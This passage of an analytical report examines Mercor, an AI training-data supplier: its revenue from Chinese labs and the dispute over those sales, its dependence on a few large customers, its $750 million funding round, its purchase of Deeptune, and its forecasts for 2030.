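硅星人 gives the example of 10,000 records of what users do in an app, which would cost a Chinese lab 10 million to 30 million yuan, or roughly $1.5 million to $4.4 million. Two to five purchases of that size would make up Mercor's $7.5 million in Chinese revenue for the quarter, so the Chinese share could easily double or halve from one quarter to the next.

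Chinese labs apparently spend far more with Mercor's competitors. Forbes's August article also includes an estimate that the six largest labs spend $500 million a year with American suppliers. Mercor's $30 million would be 6% of that. AfterQuery, a smaller American supplier, gets at least $50 million a year in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, according to the same article. Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, has traveled to China to meet lab executives.

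The $500 million figure is a rough estimate of the market's size by executives at Tencent and ByteDance, which two data-labeling entrepreneurs passed on to Forbes. None of them had seen the accounts of all six labs. AfterQuery and Mercor together account for about $80 million, so Surge, Turing and others would have to account for the remaining $420 million. Surge is big enough to account for a good part of that, but its Chinese sales are not public.

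There is also evidence that Chinese labs prefer to make this data themselves. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert visited Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Meituan, Xiaomi, 01.ai and Tsinghua University in 36 hours, as well as Alibaba's Beijing office. According to a summary of his essay *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Lambert, 2026), one of the main differences he listed between Chinese and Western labs is that Chinese labs build their data for reinforcement learning rather than buy it.

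Other reporting suggests that some of the same labs also buy. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, according to EconoTimes's account of the November 11 investigation. Forbes had earlier described messages suggesting purchases between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not identify what Alibaba bought. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these did much to improve their models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

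These accounts are consistent if the labs build most of what they need and buy the rest. Lambert's visits were short, and a lab has little reason to tell a visiting American which American companies it buys from. He also did not visit Tencent or ByteDance, whose executives were the source of the $500 million estimate. At a machine learning conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, Tencent had a list of data it wanted to buy, covering finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

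Mercor trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model for its September guide, but this is weak evidence that Alibaba was a customer. Alibaba publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, so Mercor could have trained it without selling Alibaba anything.

### The planned office in Asia

Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more customers there, including Chinese model developers, two people with knowledge of the plan told The Information (*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

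For Chinese labs to make up 10% of a $2 billion run rate, Mercor would have to sell them $200 million a year. That is almost seven times the second-quarter pace and two fifths of what they reportedly spend with American suppliers. Mercor would also face local competitors. 硅星人 reported that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was in talks in September to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Alibaba was reportedly leading the round, with Tencent and the venture firm HongShan taking part. If the deal closed, Alibaba and Tencent, two of Mercor's most likely Chinese customers, would own part of a rival.

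A supplier in China can also hire Chinese lawyers and accountants more easily than Mercor can. Mercor's strength is in American and European professionals, so it would probably sell best to Chinese labs that want their models to do well abroad. Its listing for lawyers who could work in both Chinese and English would suit such a lab, although an American lab might want the same lawyers to improve its model's Chinese.

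### The dispute of December 2026

The argument over these sales became public in early December, when Ali Ansari, who runs the supplier micro1, and a founder of Scale AI criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Forbes reported the dispute, and Kulikova (2026) summarized it for the Russian business site RB.RU in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Her headline describes the accusation as selling OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to China. Foody confirmed that Mercor had Chinese customers but said they accounted for less than 1% of revenue. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

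Foody's figure and the 2% that Forbes reported in August could both be accurate. At Sacra's estimate of a $3 billion run rate at the end of October, 1% is $30 million a year, which is also 2% of second-quarter revenue on an annual basis. Mercor's Chinese sales could therefore have stayed flat while the rest of the company doubled. Foody may also have been averaging over a longer period. For example, if Mercor sold nothing to Chinese labs in the first quarter, their share of revenue for the half-year was about 1.2%. Foody has not said which months his figure covers, and he had an obvious reason to choose the lowest accurate number.

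The phrase "selling the data of OpenAI and Anthropic" is ambiguous. It could mean that Mercor sold a Chinese lab tasks that OpenAI had ordered and paid for, which would be handing over a customer's property. ChinaTalk's evidence, as EconoTimes describes it, concerns software-engineering environments sold to Alibaba, and it doesn't establish that another lab had ordered them.

A subtler transfer is more likely and harder to prevent. Suppose OpenAI orders several thousand accounting tasks. Its researchers and Mercor's experts spend months working out which mistakes matter, how to word the rubric, and how hard the tasks should be. Mercor keeps that experience after it delivers the tasks, and can have the same experts write a new set for its catalog. A lab that licenses the new set avoids much of the trial and error without seeing OpenAI's files. Roko's Basilisk describes suppliers in general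 working this way, and Forbes reported that ready-made datasets may shorten the time Chinese labs spend testing how to train.

Foody could therefore be right that Mercor has not helped anyone copy a model, while his critics are right that American labs' spending has made Mercor's product more useful to their Chinese competitors. Anthropic likewise benefits when Mercor learns from an OpenAI project, so the critics' objection is to the buyer being Chinese.

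Their case depends on how valuable this material is. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, written shortly after the March breach, describes specialized datasets as one large reason models kept improving after the labs had used up most of the web, and as an American advantage that was disappearing. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips for a similar reason, but no rule stops a company from selling a Chinese lab a file of legal tasks.

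*Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026), a New York Post article, quoted Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He objected to companies that "package up our best human expertise" and sell it to firms with ties to the Chinese military, and he wanted data suppliers to choose between those customers and the US government. Such a requirement would affect Mercor directly, because it told its staff in late July that it had won a federal contract. Neither the contract's value nor the agency is public.

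One defense of selling to Chinese customers is that it is legal. Sean Cai, a data consultant, also told Forbes that restrictions would hurt American open-source AI, because only the two or three richest labs could afford to build their own expert networks. This argument works only if suppliers need Chinese money to stay in business. Otherwise an American open-source lab such as Reflection AI could keep buying from Mercor as before. Mercor doesn't depend on Chinese customers, who provide about 2% of its revenue, but AfterQuery might.

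Roko's Basilisk similarly claims that Chinese sales support part of these companies' business because resold datasets earn the best margins. The effect on Mercor is limited. Even if all $7.5 million of its second-quarter Chinese revenue came from the catalog and cost nothing to deliver, it would be only about 6% of the roughly $124 million that Mercor kept after direct costs.

The critics also have commercial reasons to speak up. micro1 sells to the same labs, and Mercor tried to hire its staff in February 2026. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) quotes messages promising an "extremely aggressive offer" and cash signing bonuses. Scale, which Gizmodo noted had recently cut 14% of its workforce, sued Mercor over trade secrets in September 2025. Both companies would gain if American labs stopped trusting Mercor. Scale can at least point to 2024, when it walked away from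 a deal with ByteDance on national security grounds and lost the business to competitors.

Sales to Chinese labs are a small share of Mercor's revenue, but they matter because they could make American labs trust it less. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* concludes from Google's plan to leave Scale that "neutrality is now part of the product." If an American lab that supplied 10% of a $2 billion run rate left over sales to China, Mercor would lose $200 million a year, nearly seven times what Chinese labs were paying it. No lab is known to have left for this reason. OpenAI and Anthropic may also care less about the Chinese sales than about what their own orders reveal, a risk they already accept by sharing a supplier.

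### The example of Appen

Appen, the Australian labeling company, is the standard example of the risk of relying on a few large customers. Its five largest once supplied about 80% of its revenue, and when they changed their plans, Appen had no customers of similar size to replace them.

Mercor has the same weakness. Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* argues that the newer data companies seem to lack any lasting protection from competitors, and reports that labs such as Anthropic have tried many of them. A lab that already buys from four suppliers can drop Mercor by giving its next project to one of the others.

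Orders can fall even when a supplier's product is good. Palazzolo, in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, notes that data suppliers' customers have cut their spending from time to time. Appen, the company in her title, turned to Chinese AI developers after its troubles with American ones. Mercor is looking to the same market while its American business is still growing, so it is in a much better position to turn work down than Appen was.

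If Mercor lost a customer that supplied 30% of its revenue, as Appen did when Google left, its June run rate would fall from $2 billion to $1.4 billion, roughly its level in May. Mercor would save on contractors' pay, but at a 33% margin it would still lose about $200 million a year that had been paying for staff, software and computing. Those costs would not fall automatically with revenue.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Appen's 80% came from five customers, while Mercor's 91% comes from a category of customers that included about a dozen large labs in October 2025. Mercor's run rate also kept rising after Meta stopped buying because its other customers increased their orders, which Appen's remaining customers did not do.

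The two companies also sold different things. The labs' move from simple labeling to specialist work hurt Appen and helped Mercor. The next change could hurt Mercor, for example if models learn to write good rubrics with little help from experts.

Having a dozen labs as customers protects Mercor if one leaves, but not if they all cut back together. The labs compete in the same market, raise money from many of the same investors, and follow one another's training methods closely. If every foundation model company reduced its orders by a quarter, a $2 billion run rate would fall by about $455 million. Ramp, Citi and Mercor's other business customers were spending about $110 million a year in the first half of 2026, so they would need to spend roughly five times as much to make up the difference.

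## Revenue and the customer base after June 2026

Mercor expected its growth to slow in the second half of 2026. It told potential investors that its run rate would reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year, according to 茄子. That is 40% above June's $2 billion, or just under 6% growth a month. In the spring, the run rate had doubled in about four months.

Sacra estimates that Mercor's run rate reached $3 billion at the end of October. That would mean it had grown by almost 11% a month since June and passed the year-end forecast two months early. Sacra does not publish the calculation behind this outside estimate.

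Mercor has not published a revenue total for any month after June. Foody gave no revenue figure when he announced a new funding round on November 10, and Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, cited the $2 billion from Foody's July post. Foody had announced earlier milestones quickly, so his silence is a little odd if revenue was near a $3 billion run rate, but he could have had other reasons for it.

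Payments to contractors allow a rough check on the run rate. If contractors still receive two thirds of revenue, a $3 billion run rate would mean paying them about $5.5 million a day. The latest published figure, from around July, is about $4 million a day, which corresponds to a run rate of $2.2 billion. The June pace therefore seems to have held into the summer, and only Sacra's estimate puts the run rate much higher by the autumn.

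If Mercor's annualized run rate grew steadily to $2.8 billion in December, the company would bring in about $1.2 billion in the second half of 2026 and $1.8 billion for the year. If the run rate reached $3 billion in October and stayed there, the year's total would be nearly $2 billion. Either total would be far higher than 2025 revenue, which was about $361 million.

### The $750 million round

In early July Mercor told investors that it could raise money at a $20 billion valuation and already had at least one term sheet (a written outline of a proposed investment) at that price, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Dina. Mercor wanted $500 million and expected to close the round by the end of the month, Nieva (2026) reported for Forbes in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd*. The round was still unconfirmed on September 10, according to 硅星人. When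 Foody announced it two months later, the amount had grown to $750 million at the same valuation.

Part of the $750 million round went to employees through a tender offer, in which investors buy shares that staff already own. Riley notes that Mercor has not said how the money was split. If employees sold $250 million of shares, Mercor would have received the $500 million it had set out to raise.

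Mercor named 13 investors but didn't identify a lead investor, the one who normally negotiates the price. Benchmark, Felicis and General Catalyst invested again, and the new investors included Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom. Nvidia already bought data from Mercor for its own open models. It would also benefit if Foody gets ordinary businesses to train open models for their own work, as he wants to, because that would require chips like the ones Nvidia sells. Nvidia's stake gives it a reason to keep ordering from Mercor, so its orders are weaker evidence of demand than an outsider's would be.

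The table compares the two latest valuations with different measures of revenue. The amounts kept are calculated using gross margins of 27% for 2025 and 33% for 2026.

| Valuation and run rate | Multiple of gross revenue | Kept after direct costs, annualized | Multiple of the amount kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion; about $800 million in October 2025 (estimated from payouts) | 12.5 | $216 million | 46 |
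| $20 billion; $2 billion in June 2026 | 10 | $660 million | 30 |
| $20 billion; $2.8 billion at the end of 2026 (company forecast) | 7.1 | $924 million | 22 |
| $20 billion; $3 billion in October 2026 (outside estimate) | 6.7 | $990 million | 20 |

Mercor's valuation doubled in a year when the revenue it kept at least tripled. Investors were therefore paying less for each dollar of that revenue, as they usually do when a company gets bigger and its growth slows. They also had reasons for caution. Julia Hornstein of The Information pointed to the risk that one of the big AI companies could switch to a rival, and contractors were suing over the March breach. However, Sacra reports that Scale dropped its trade-secrets suit "with prejudice", which means Scale cannot bring the same claims again.

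The $20 billion price looks much higher when measured against what customers had paid. Mercor took in roughly $915 million in the 12 months to June 2026 (about $300 million in the second half of 2025 and $614 million in the first half of 2026), so the price was about 22 times a year's gross revenue.

The price stayed the same from July to November. If the run rate rose by half in that time, the new investors paid a much lower multiple of revenue than the July figure. They may have agreed on the price in the summer and taken months to complete the paperwork. Or Mercor may have grown less than Sacra estimates.

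### Deeptune

On July 9, during talks with investors, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup backed by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Deeptune builds working copies of office software, such as Excel, Salesforce and Slack, where AI agents can practice without touching a company's real records. Lazarus compared the copies to flight simulators. Foody said Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

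Mercor was already building simulated workplaces, and Foody told Lazarus that Mercor led the market. Its experts could write the tasks and scoring rules, and Deeptune had the programs to run them in. Owning the programs could also make Mercor more profitable, because a copy of a spreadsheet program costs about the same to build whether one lab uses it or ten. If a copy costs $200,000, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each task when used for 200 tasks and $100 when used for 2,000.

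The purchase came too late to affect June's run rate. Sacra's October estimate may include some of Deeptune's sales, which neither company has published.

Foody had personally invested in Deeptune's $43 million funding round about three months before the deal closed. He told Lazarus that a possible acquisition "was in a lot of ways the main motivation" for investing. Dina raised a possible conflict of interest, since Foody ran the buyer and owned part of the seller. The companies did not disclose the price, so outsiders cannot tell how much he made on his investment.

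However, Foody's shares in Mercor gave him a reason to keep Deeptune's price down. Nieva put each founder's fortune at an estimated $4.3 billion if the round closed at a $20 billion valuation, which implies that each owns a little over a fifth of Mercor. Every extra dollar Mercor paid for Deeptune would therefore cost Foody more than 20 cents. He would gain from a higher price only if he owned more than a fifth of Deeptune, which is unlikely for an individual who joined a $43 million round. His stake in Deeptune could still have made him favor it over another company that would have suited Mercor better.

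Four months later, Salesforce, which owns Slack, became a shareholder in Mercor, which trains agents on copies of Salesforce's products. This may suit Salesforce well, since businesses will want agents that can use the software they already have.

### Whether labs will keep needing experts

Some researchers think simulated workplaces could replace human feedback in certain areas, according to 茄子. If a task is to correct an invoice in an accounting program, the program can check the result itself. Other AI models can write variations on the task, and perhaps the rubrics too. On this view, a lab would need experts much less after paying them to set up the first few examples.

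Experiments by Gunjal and colleagues support part of this argument, because AI-written rubrics worked about as well as physicians' when the AI had good reference answers. Experts could therefore lose the work of writing rubrics but still be needed to write reference answers. Grading is more automated in software engineering, where automatic tests can grade a finished repair.

Mercor replies that human experts remain irreplaceable in complicated, high-stakes fields such as law. A simulated law office can check whether an agent saved a contract in the right folder, but someone has to decide whether the contract protects the client. In Mercor's tests, AI judges agreed with human experts least often in law, and models still score lower in law than in banking or consulting.

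硅星人 describes a Mercor listing for lawyers who could work in Chinese and English, which gives an idea of the expertise that customers still paid for. Applicants needed an advanced law degree, native-level Mandarin and at least two years of legal practice in China, and they had to pass two AI interviews and then a paid trial. The work included translating and rewriting Chinese legal material and checking that it used the right terms and described the legal system correctly. Few people can do this, and a simulated office would not teach a model what Chinese law requires.

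Law may not stay difficult for AI models for long. The best law score on APEX-Agents nearly tripled between February and November 2026, and although Mercor meanwhile made the test clearer, much of the rise must reflect real improvement. Foody's broader answer is that the United States has more than 800 occupations, all of which include work on which nobody has tested a model. Expanding into those occupations would give Mercor more work but would not help the lawyers, and the later professions may be worth less to the labs.

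Payments to contractors show no sign of falling demand so far. Contractors received about $410 million in the first half of 2026, compared with about $264 million in all of 2025, and weekly payments doubled between May and July. Labs were buying simulated workplaces throughout this period, and these still took a lot of expert work to make.

Contractors received a smaller share of Mercor's revenue as its margin widened. If the margin widened because Mercor reused software and finished tasks, rather than because it raised prices, the amount of work for contractors could keep growing only as long as sales grew faster than the contractors' share shrank.

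### Selling to other businesses

Mercor named three companies in its fundraising materials, Citi, Ramp and Blue Owl. Its pitch to companies like these is that a good general-purpose model can still fail at their particular work. Adarsh Hiremath, whom Riley describes as co-chief executive with Foody, said such models fail on "the systems, policies and edge cases that define how a specific business runs."

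A bank that wanted an agent to check loan applications might start by having Mercor's experts write test cases based on the bank's lending rules. Several models would attempt the cases, and the bank would see how accurate each model was and what it cost to run. Mercor could then train an open model on more cases and turn the model's mistakes into new cases. Sacra lists products for most of these steps, including tools that record how employees work and turn the recordings into instructions for an agent.

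Such a project need not be very expensive. Mercor used 1,928 tasks in its September training trial, which would cost about $2.2 million at the earlier hypothetical contract's price of $1,125 a task. A large bank could afford that, but it could also buy a ready-made agent from OpenAI or Anthropic and wait for the next model to do better.

Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which invested in the November round, told Riley that labs had been the main buyers of this kind of data so far. He expects that to change as open models become good enough for businesses to build on. Mercor opened offices in New York and London during 2026 to be closer to such businesses. Foody did not say in November how much these customers were spending. The latest figure is from the first half of the year, when customers other than AI labs accounted for 9% of revenue.

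Trust could be a bigger obstacle than price. Banks and law firms are reluctant to share their records, and Mercor has so far helped the labs get around this by hiring people who used to work at those firms. It now wants the firms to show it how they work, but most of its revenue comes from the labs.

Foody presents this as an advantage. He wrote that the clearest picture of valuable work "lives inside enterprises" and that what Mercor learns on one side "makes us better on the other." A bank's lawyers might read that as a warning, because Mercor can promise to keep each client's files separate, but its staff and experts will still remember what they learned. The March breach also makes it harder to convince clients that their files will stay separate.

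Mercor also offers businesses a service called "data monetization" on the website where Foody published the announcement. Old emails, chats and project files are useful for training AI agents because they show how people reached a result, including their mistakes and changes of mind. A startup that has closed would be a more willing seller than a bank, since it has no business left to protect and may have creditors to pay.

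The people in those records may see it differently. Employees wrote the messages for their colleagues, and customers may have sent personal details to get help. Few would have expected a later owner to sell the files for AI training. Removing names helps, but a message about a manager's illness or a disputed bonus can still identify someone. Former employees would also struggle to object, because the company they would complain to no longer exists.

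### The forecasts for 2030

In its fundraising materials, Mercor forecast a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, according to 茄子. It expected AI startups and large companies to bring in more revenue than the labs by 2028, and the labs' share of revenue to fall below a third by 2030.

硅星人 adds that Mercor forecast gross revenue of nearly $69 billion for 2030, with 57% from "Fortune 2000" companies, apparently the 2,000 largest. It credits the figure to materials The Information obtained. No second source confirms it, and 茄子 omits it from a summary that gives the same margin and the same share for the labs.

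The $69 billion figure could be a translation error. Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million, so a misplaced digit could turn $6.9 billion into $69 billion. But $6.9 billion would mean growth of only about 25% a year from the end of 2026, a surprisingly low forecast for a company whose revenue had just grown fivefold. Mercor probably did tell investors $69 billion, but relying on that figure without the original document would be unwise.

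Mercor would have to multiply its revenue by 2.2 every year to get from a $2.8 billion run rate at the end of 2026 to $69 billion four years later. If the $69 billion is the total for 2030, it is fairer to compare it with the $1.8 billion that Mercor was on course to take in during 2026, which raises the yearly multiple to 2.5. Mercor's own forecast for the second half of 2026 is equivalent to just under a doubling each year, so growth would have to speed up again and stay faster for four years, which rarely happens as companies get larger.

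The breakdown by customer is even harder to believe. The table compares the forecast with annualized revenue, calculated by doubling revenue from the first half of 2026.

| Customers | First half of 2026, annualized | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs | $1.1 billion | Under $23 billion |
| Fortune 2000 companies | Part of $0.11 billion | About $39 billion |
| AI startups and others | The rest of the $0.11 billion | At least $7 billion |
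| All customers | $1.2 billion | $69 billion |

Large companies would have to spend at least 350 times as much as they did in early 2026. If all 2,000 became customers, each would pay an average of almost $20 million a year, enough for nine projects like the $2.2 million example. The labs could spend up to 20 times as much as before, and their share of revenue would still fall below a third. For an investor concerned about dependence on the labs, other customers' spending in dollars is a better measure than the labs' share, which would also fall if the labs bought less.

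The margin forecast is more believable, at least for a while. If ordinary projects kept earning a 33% margin, and Mercor also sold software and finished tasks that cost nothing to deliver, those sales would need to make up 19% of revenue for an overall margin of 46%, and 34% for 56%. Because software has running costs, the actual shares would have to be somewhat higher. Deeptune's reusable applications and Mercor's catalog of finished tasks both help. But reaching 46% in 2027 would require a rise of 13 percentage points in little more than a year, about twice the improvement between 2025 and the spring of 2026.

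Mercor's forecast of a 56% margin on $69 billion in revenue would leave 44%, or about $30 billion, for direct costs. If nearly all of that went to contractors at $85 an hour, it would pay for around 360 million hours a year, or roughly 600,000 people working 11 or 12 hours a week. In the spring of 2026, Mercor had a little over 30,000 contractors active each week. Under this plan, it would pay experts a smaller share of its revenue and find work for about 20 times as many of them.

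Mercor wrote these forecasts to sell shares, and the investors do not seem to have taken the 2030 figures literally. Revenue of $69 billion at a 56% margin would leave Mercor about $39 billion a year after direct costs, nearly twice the $20 billion at which the investors valued the whole company. Even at five times that $39 billion, a quarter of the lowest multiple in the valuation table, Mercor would be worth about $193 billion in 2030. Anyone who bought at the $20 billion valuation would then have earned about 76% a year, and investors confident of such a return would have bid the price up.
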